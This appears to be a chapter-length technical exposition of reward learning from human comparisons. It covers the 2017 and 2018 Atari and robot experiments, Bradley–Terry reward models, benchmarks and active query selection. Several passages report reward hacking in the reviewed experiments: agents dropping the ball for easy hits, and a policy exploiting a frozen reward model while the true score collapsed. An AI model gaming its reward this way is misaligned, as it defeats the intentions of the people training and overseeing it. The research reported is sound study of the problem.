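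APRIL was tested on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the system had to choose drug doses that shrank a tumour without too much toxicity. After about 15 rankings by a simulated expert, it performed as well as an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

### Why the problems stayed small

These methods needed simple descriptions of behaviour. APRIL and its predecessor assumed that an attempt's value was a weighted sum of the time spent in each state. The clustering produced these features automatically, although Christiano and colleagues describe them as hand-coded. However, the number of clusters grew exponentially with finer distinctions between the robot's readings. Wilson and colleagues assumed a policy with between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers, and a simulator that could start from any situation they chose. These assumptions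 do not fit a game that the learner sees only as pixels on a screen.

The experiments also gave little evidence of how much human time the methods would need. Programs answered the questions in the tests by Akrour and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, so long attempts took up no one's time. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues did in their later experiments, but used less than ten times as much human time because they showed short clips.

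### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, which let them drop the simple features. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy practised in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to a rater.
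3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The policy could practise for hours between answers, because the latest reward model scored every step.

Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. The rater could choose either clip, say they were equally good, or say they could not be compared. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. Unlike the excerpts in Wilson and colleagues' tests, the two clips generally began from different situations. The instructions asked raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there. Before rating an Atari game, raters played it for five minutes.

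The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The system averaged their predictions. To pick questions, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. The first questions used clips from an untrained policy, and the rate of questions gradually fell after that.

Like many other preference learners, the model converted the difference between two clips' predicted rewards into a probability that the rater would prefer one of them. It also included a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is clear. Without this allowance, the reward model would be trained to fit each slip as a real preference. Half of the random answers would go to the worse clip, so the predicted chance that a rater would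 choose the better one was at most 95%, even for the most obvious pair.

The researchers also removed other clues about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They removed the signal that a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, since a policy could learn from that signal alone that falling is bad.

### Robots, games and a backflip

Most of the experiments had a true reward or game score, which was not given to the policy when it learned from comparisons. The researchers could therefore compare training on human comparisons, training on comparisons by a "synthetic oracle" (a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward), and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

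On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. With 1,400 oracle comparisons, training on the learned reward did slightly better than training on the true one, possibly because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes early learning easier.

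The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game, and each comparison showed two 25-step clips. The raters therefore saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about 0.55% of the policy's experience. With oracle comparisons, the policy came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never did so on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of oracle comparisons, or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer oracle comparisons.

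In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the true score. A policy that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any points to learn from. The raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the policy could learn before it managed to pass a car.

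The backflip had no true reward to measure performance against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a car learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this.

Contractors who knew nothing about the method gave most of the human feedback on the standard tasks, but the researchers gave it for two of the robot tasks and for these three new behaviours. Each result from human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, whereas the oracle results are averages of three or five runs. The experiments are strong evidence that the procedure can work with little feedback, but weaker evidence about how much worse human feedback is than an oracle's on any particular task.

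### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, using oracle comparisons throughout.

Training worked much worse when all the comparisons were collected at the start. In Pong, a version of table tennis, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early play, and the policy pursued that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

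The researchers also tried having people compare single frames instead of clips, but only on the robot tasks, where it did much worse. Comparing clips provided more information than comparing frames, though less per frame. Very short clips saved little time because raters needed a while to understand what they were seeing. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which judging time increased linearly with length.

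On some tasks, choosing pairs by the networks' disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and suggest choosing questions by how useful the answer is expected to be, as APRIL had tried to do.

The researchers also replaced the comparisons with exact scores for each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where the system avoided this problem by using only the sign of each reward, neither was consistently better. These tests used an oracle rather than people, so they could not show whether people give comparisons more consistently than scores, which was the researchers' main reason for using comparisons.

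### The price of an answer

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and the standard tasks each needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for an Atari game cost about $36, based on about 5,000 answers given over five hours at the US minimum wage. A day's computing cost about $25. They argued that reducing the amount of feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because the labour and computing costs were already comparable.

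This estimate includes only the time spent answering, and it depends on people being able to answer each question in seconds. If each question took ten minutes, the total would be well over a hundred times as large.

### Adding demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) set out to fix two weaknesses in the procedure. A policy that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

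Their agent began by imitating an expert game tester, usually over three to nine games. It then learned from comparisons much as in the 2017 procedure, while continuing to train on the demonstrations. One version also added comparisons automatically, pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better. A program with access to the true score answered most of the comparison questions, up to 6,800 for each game.

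Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games. The average scores below are for the version with extra comparisons.

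| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

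The agent did better than the demonstrations in games where the demonstrations were weak. In six of the nine games it scored lower than the expert, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored less than a tenth as much. The learned reward only partly explains this, since an agent trained on the true score also scored lower than the expert in five of those six games.

When contractors replaced the program, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to teach things the score did not reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which did not lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get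 an easy hit at the restart.

Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, and that it slowed the reward model's training. They went back to random pairs and a single network.

To test what happens when people stop giving feedback, they also froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behaviour that the model scored highly by mistake, so the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

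In the ordinary procedure, a trick like this shows up in the clips once the agent uses it often, and people can mark it as bad in the next comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Even with fresh comparisons, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when many of the answers were wrong.

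## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models, including the one in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 procedure, use the Bradley–Terry model to derive scores from raters' choices. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and it remains the usual choice for language models.

### From scores to probabilities

Suppose every summary has a strength, which is a positive number, and a rater's chance of choosing summary A over summary B is A's share of their combined strength:

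P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A summary twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. A neural network's output can be negative, so the model writes each strength as the exponential of a score, s = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable.

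Let A be the summary of the beach post that mentions the first ever date and the cycling, and let B be the less detailed one. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is σ(0.8), or about 69%.

The reward model trains on the same logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy) as supervised fine-tuning, applied to a choice between two summaries instead of the next word. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater picks B. Training raises the chosen summary's score and lowers the other's in proportion to how unexpected the choice was, so the adjustment is proportional to 0.31 after a choice of A and 0.69 after a choice of B. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences in reward.

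### Working back from counts

The same formula gives scores from a record of wins and losses, since the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, the odds are 4 to 1 and A's score is ln 4, or 1.39, higher than B's. If B beats a third summary, C, in 7 of 10, the odds are 7 to 3 and B's score is 0.85 higher than C's. A's score is then 2.23 higher than C's, which predicts that A would beat C about 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

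This prediction makes it possible to catch the model out. Suppose raters do compare A with C, and A wins only 6 of 10. The order of the three summaries is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three results. The best-fitting scores are a compromise:

| Comparison | Observed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 67% |
| B beats C | 70% | 57% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |

With ten comparisons per pair, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about one time in eight. With a hundred per pair and the same percentages, that falls to about one in a million, and the developers should conclude that one score per summary is not enough. Perhaps raters looked for accuracy when comparing A with B but for brevity when comparing A with C, or different people judged different pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation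 to a complex process, though how closely people follow the model is a separate question.

### Turning a language model into a reward model

Raters usually see each pair of summaries only once, so developers can't calculate scores by counting how often each summary is preferred. They need a model that can score a new summary by its similarity to others, and a language model already represents much of what makes texts similar.

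Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe the usual conversion. A language model ends in a layer that produces a probability for every possible next token. Developers remove this and put in a small layer that produces a single number, the score, once the model has read the prompt and the complete answer. During training the same network scores both answers in a pair separately, and the loss depends on the difference. The reward model often starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. (Direct preference optimisation applies a similar loss to the policy's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model.)

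Developers have usually made only one pass through the comparisons when training a reward model, for fear of overfitting. But when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a range of reward models for *RewardBench 2*, a set of tests for such models, eight of their best eighteen were trained with two passes.

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, keep the ability to write and use it to analyse both answers before giving a verdict. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output a score do better at 7 or 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

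### Ties and rankings

The Bradley–Terry model gives a tie no probability, because the chances that A wins and that B wins add up to 100%. The half-votes that Christiano and colleagues used for ties still work well with this loss. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss for a tie is the average of 0.37 and 1.17, which is 0.77. With equal scores it is 0.69, the lowest possible value, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

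Raters can also rank several answers at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. If C has a score of 0, the chance that A comes first is 57%, and the chance that B then beats C is 60%. Multiplying these gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 34%.

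A simpler method splits the ranking into pairs, so four ranked answers give six comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* took this approach. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the right reward if raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. Fitting whole rankings makes better use of a large dataset, because the six pairs are not independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues consider only short rankings, since people have trouble comparing many things at once, and cite advice to rank at most seven items.

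### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the score of every summary of the beach post changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted choices. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot determine this constant, which may differ from one prompt to the next. This does not affect the policy, because it only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given. But if a developer ranks answers to different prompts by their scores, the ranking may reflect the constants. Scores for answers to the same prompt also need careful interpretation. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) warns that scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

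In tasks with many steps, comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited comparisons. For example, a robot might earn 10 points for bringing a cup from the kitchen. A second reward might also give it 3 points for entering the kitchen and take them away when it leaves or the attempt ends. Every complete attempt has the same total under both rewards, so comparing complete attempts cannot distinguish them. Such adjustments, known as potential shaping, are harmless because they never change which policy is best, even in a different environment.

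Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two rewards, because a clip may show the robot entering the kitchen but not leaving. Skalse and colleagues proved that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare every possible fragment of behaviour, including single steps, the raters' choices determine the reward of every step that can occur.

This result depends on the raters' mistakes. A rater who picks A 69% of the time reveals that the scores differ by 0.8. A rater who always picks the better summary gives the same answers whether the difference is 0.8 or 8, so reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that the information about the size of the difference comes from the exact form of the assumed noise, and that other kinds of error would not provide it.

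How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and they propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative way to train one. Order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for choosing between actions with uncertain results. Suppose a robot can either get outcome B for certain or take an even chance between a better outcome A and a worse outcome C. If A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0, it should choose B, but if they are worth 10, 4 and 0, it should gamble, even though the order is the same. The size of the scores matters for language models too, because training weighs the score against the penalty for straying from the reference policy, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving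 the penalty.

The gap is more serious for situations that could not arise during training. If raters judged a robot only in a flat without stairs, their comparisons don't constrain the reward for throwing itself down a staircase. The network will still assign that action a reward, but the value depends on how the network happens to generalise. The same problem arises when a model trained to score summaries of Reddit posts is applied to summaries of legal contracts. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nothing can be guaranteed when the situations reachable in the old and new environments are very different, and they suggest collecting data from several environments to narrow the range of reward functions that fit.

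### How many comparisons are enough

Unlimited comparisons are a convenient fiction, and Zhu and colleagues asked what a limited number can achieve. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is then of order

√(d/n)

plus a small allowance for bad luck. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons this is 0.1, and halving it takes 40,000 comparisons.

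The constant in front of the bound can be large. If rewards lie between −5 and 5 instead of −1 and 1, the bound grows about thirtyfold. When the rewards of two answers differ by 5, raters pick the better answer 99.3% of the time, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell a difference of 5 from a difference of 8.

The bound also measures error only along the features in which the compared answers differed. If the two summaries in every pair were equally long, no number of comparisons would show how raters value length. Zhu and colleagues can therefore guarantee a good policy only under a coverage condition, which requires the comparisons to have tested the features that distinguish the best policy's answers from a typical answer.

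Even when the comparisons cover the best answers well, a policy that simply picks the highest estimated reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible actions where this policy's expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more, however many comparisons are collected. The policy can fail because one or two lucky results can give a very high score to an answer that raters have hardly ever seen. A pessimistic policy avoids this by scoring each answer at the low end of its plausible range, so a rarely tested answer needs strong evidence in its favour. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

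Large neural networks don't fit these assumptions, since they learn their features during training. But the theory supports using the KL penalty, as Stiennon and colleagues did, to keep summaries close to the kind that raters have compared.

### Testing on comparisons the model has not seen

One advantage of a separate reward model, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, is that developers can test it before using it to train a policy. They hold back some of the comparisons and measure the model's accuracy, which is the share of those comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. All the pairs from one ranking should go into either the training set or the test set, or the test will contain answers the model has already trained on.

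A reward model can't reach 100% accuracy when raters disagree with each other. If raters split 69 to 31 over a pair of summaries, even the correct scores match only 69% of their answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the differences between scores are, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration as a further test. When a well-calibrated model gives its favoured answer a 69% chance of being chosen, raters choose that answer about 69% of the time.

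Public benchmarks allow comparisons between reward models from different developers. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts the reward model has to give the one correct answer a higher score than three faulty ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The prompts fall into six groups:

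- factual accuracy
- mathematics
- safety
- staying on topic
- obeying exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u"
- ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow"

In the last group, a model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than any gap among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" when both were right would train the policy to favour "red" for no good reason.

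Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% for following exact instructions.

### Does a good score predict a good policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its results in practice depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

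They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For PPO, the benchmark scores were useful for identifying poor reward models but not for ranking decent ones. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 improved the policy by about the same amount. Some of the highest scorers did worse because they had been built from a different model than the policy, even when both descended from the same original. Reward models trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO also did badly.

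Earlier work found the same contrast. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models of varying quality by reversing some of the labels in their training data, and used each in turn in place of human judgement. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling but only 0.61 with those of PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* went with worse results after training.

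One explanation is that training needs scores that are far enough apart as well as in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write. Such a model may score prose far above gibberish but give two decent summaries almost the same score. It can rank every pair correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. In their experiments, a reward model with perfect accuracy but little variation in its scores improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own answers correctly.

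After one pass through the training prompts, the variation in scores had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, and the average of variation and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because the benefit from a less accurate model levels off sooner and may reverse. Since variation depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model for one policy may be poor for another.

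Another explanation is that benchmarks test reward models on answers unlike those the policy writes. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained only on answers from other models, ranked 76% of such answers correctly but only 59% of those written by the policy it was meant to train. They found that reward models like this were poor at training policies. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. Their reward models differed only in how many training labels had been reversed, which may be why the source of the test answers made little difference.

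In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically, for a simplified policy, that some of a reward model's errors do no harm and some even help. A wrong score for an answer that the policy hardly ever writes has almost no effect. If the policy often writes mediocre summaries and rarely writes excellent ones, an accurate reward can leave it stuck on the mediocre ones for a long time, while a reward that scores them too low moves it off them. The researchers also adjusted measures of accuracy to weight errors by the harm they do. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

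A reward model can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. They trained the same policy with each. The reward rose steadily both times, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

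The models' written analyses suggest why. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but gives the reply's bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an unsound reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, and two reward models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the experiment shows that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to opposite results.

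*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly found that three reward models that output scores did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the policy already writes, whereas PPO changes what the policy writes and can lead it to answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

Developers can therefore reasonably use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones. Malik and colleagues suggest following the top scorer's training recipe, starting from a model of the same lineage as the policy, rather than simply downloading the top scorer. Training a policy with each candidate is a more direct test, but Wen and colleagues note that it is expensive and that a bad result does not show whether the reward model or the policy's training was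 at fault.

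## Choosing what to ask and which pairs to show

A reward model can learn only what the raters' judgements reveal, so developers have to decide what kind of judgement to ask for and which of the policy's attempts to show. Most pick prompts at random and ask raters to choose between two attempts. Alternatives to both practices can produce more information from the same amount of rater time.

### Six forms of feedback

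Besides choosing between two attempts, people can score, rank, correct or comment on them, and someone watching a robot can press a stop button. Information theory measures how much each kind of answer can reveal, in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely. A question with n possible answers provides at most log₂ n bits. For example, four summaries can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them provides at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

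| Form | Effort | Most that one answer can reveal | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of five | One attempt to read | 2.3 bits | Raters use the scale differently, and their standards drift |
| Choice between two | Two attempts to read | 1 bit | Raters guess when the two are close, and can't show that both are bad |
| Ranking of four | Four attempts to read and sort | 4.6 bits | Raters order the middle ones carelessly |
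| Correction | The person must know a better version | Many bits, because many other changes were possible | People fix the obvious fault and leave the rest |
| Emergency stop | One key press, but constant attention | 1 bit at any moment, usually much less | People stop too late, stop needlessly or aren't watching |
| Written comment | Some thought and writing | No fixed limit | The wording is ambiguous, or the system misreads it |

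These are upper limits, and careless or predictable answers reveal less. A mark out of five provides 2.3 bits only if raters use all five marks equally often and consistently. Suppose a harsh rater gives two summaries 2 and 3, and a lenient one gives them 4 and 5. Their marks differ, but both would choose the second summary, so a comparison removes the difference in their standards. Ranking four summaries takes as much reading as two separate comparisons but can reveal more than the 2 bits those comparisons provide at most. Ranking therefore saves the most time when the texts are long and raters spend most of their time reading.

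### Every answer as a choice

Developers who combine several forms of feedback need a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed one in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour by the system. The probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over all options c′)

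where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done. For a push on a robot's arm, they are all the other pushes the person could have given, each standing for the path the arm would then have taken. An instruction such as "keep away from the vase" stands for all the paths that fit it, and its reward is their average.

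An emergency stop is a choice between stopping the system and letting it carry on. Suppose a cleaning robot is rolling towards a cup, and two candidate rewards fit all the feedback people have given so far. Both give 0 for stopping. The first gives −3 for carrying on, because the cup will break, and the second gives +2, because the floor will get cleaner. With β = 1, the probability that the owner presses the button is σ(3), or 95%, under the first candidate and σ(−2), or 12%, under the second. If the owner presses it, the odds of the first candidate over the second rise by a factor of eight. If the owner doesn't, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of about 19, which is a serious mistake if the owner was in another room.

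Even the kind of feedback a person chooses to give can be informative. Someone who grabs the robot's arm instead of waiting for the next comparison probably thinks the fault is urgent. Jeon and colleagues gave this as one of two examples of information that earlier methods had not used.

The weak point of the approach is that the system has to know which options the person had. A shopper who buys the only brand on the shelf hasn't shown that they like it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that wrong assumptions about the options can lead a robot to infer the wrong reward, and that the damage depends on the kind of mistake. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the developer supplies both options.

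### Which pair teaches the most

Even among comparisons, some are much more informative than others. Suppose three reward models fit the answers so far equally well. Each model predicts how likely a rater is to choose the first summary in each of three new pairs.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Y | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.35 bits |
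| Z | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

The aim is to find out which of the three models is right. Pair Z can't help, because all three make the same prediction. Pair X can't help either, even though the rater's answer is uncertain. Only pair Y can distinguish between the models.

Information gain expresses this as a number. It is the uncertainty about the answer now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which model was right. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

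H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For pair Y the average prediction is 50%, so the uncertainty now is 1 bit. It would be 0.47 bits if either of the first two models were right and 1 bit if the third were, for an average of 0.65. The gain is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35 bits. If the rater chooses the first summary, the three models' probabilities change from a third each to 60%, 7% and 33%. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the ideal question as one where the model is uncertain but the person can answer clearly.

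Christiano and colleagues' 2017 procedure used a simpler rule, ensemble disagreement, which picks the pair with the widest spread of predictions. It would also choose Y here, but it can work less well in less obvious cases. Predictions of 30%, 50% and 70% are as widely spread as 58%, 78% and 98%, but their gains are 0.08 and 0.13 bits respectively. In the second set, an unexpected choice by the rater would almost rule out the model that had given it a 2% chance.

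Another rule, volume removal, comes from robotics. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, described a car's reward as a weighted sum of features such as its position in the lane and its distance from other cars. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer makes part of that space less plausible. Their rule picks the pair whose less helpful answer would remove the most volume. Stanford reports that a simulated car drove erratically before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

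In its usual probabilistic form, the rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the rater's answer. Any answer to pair X halves all three weights. This removes half the total, as does any answer to pair Y, so the rule gives a useless question the same score as a good one. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under volume removal, but zero under information gain. In their simulations and a study with real users, questions chosen by information gain were easier to answer and led to faster learning.

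Thompson sampling selects answers one at a time. For each one, it draws a reward model at random, giving more plausible models a better chance, and picks the answer that this model scores highest. Early on, the models score answers differently, so the draws lead to varied answers. As comparisons accumulate, their scores converge and the method settles on good answers.

### How random prompts can fail

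Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a reward model badly wrong about a rare kind of prompt, even though random choice favours no prompt over another.

Their construction can be illustrated with 10,000 posts that have two summaries each. Readers care somewhat about length and much more about accuracy. In 9,999 of the posts, the two summaries are equally accurate and the longer one is better. In the remaining post, the better summary is shorter but more accurate. Developers who ask about 100 posts at random will probably never ask about that one. The reward model then learns to score summaries by length alone, and picks the wrong summary for the unusual post. With N prompts and T questions, the probability of this is at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98% here.

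APO (active preference optimisation) asks raters about the prompt and pair of answers whose estimated difference in reward is most uncertain. Its largest error on any prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The result concerns the worst prompt, and most users would never notice a mistake on one prompt in 10,000. The mistake matters more if that prompt is a question about a drug overdose.

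In a test on writing positive film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the available comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% chosen by APO beat one trained with the random 40% about 60% of the time. APO also won about 60% of the time on requests to an assistant, when both methods had 2,000 comparisons. But the researchers had deliberately filled more than half the pool for the assistant test with near-ties, which made random selection more likely to do badly.

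### Uncertain about what?

APO resembles G-optimal design, a classical approach to designing experiments that reduces the largest uncertainty about any single prediction. D-optimal design, a related approach, shrinks the total volume of reward weights that fit the data. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both are poorly suited to preferences because they depend on how wide the uncertainty is but not on where it lies.

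Suppose the difference in reward between two summaries is somewhere between 1 and 5, and for another pair it is between −0.5 and 1. The first range is wider, so G-optimal design would ask about the first pair. But every value in that range is positive, so the first summary in that pair must be better, whereas either summary in the second pair could be. Zhao and Jun's greedy method therefore asks about the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it no longer included zero, which here is the second.

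They calculated how many questions this can save when there are d unrelated pairs and all but one have a clear winner. In the remaining pair, the rewards differ by only ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, G-optimal selection needs about d/ε² questions to order every pair correctly, while the greedy method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions compared with 200.

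On conversations with an assistant, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first and then stopped improving, because this version did not use the answers. Asking about the pairs whose predicted outcomes were closest to even started slowly but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses. Two larger reward models rated the greedy method's choices higher on average, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

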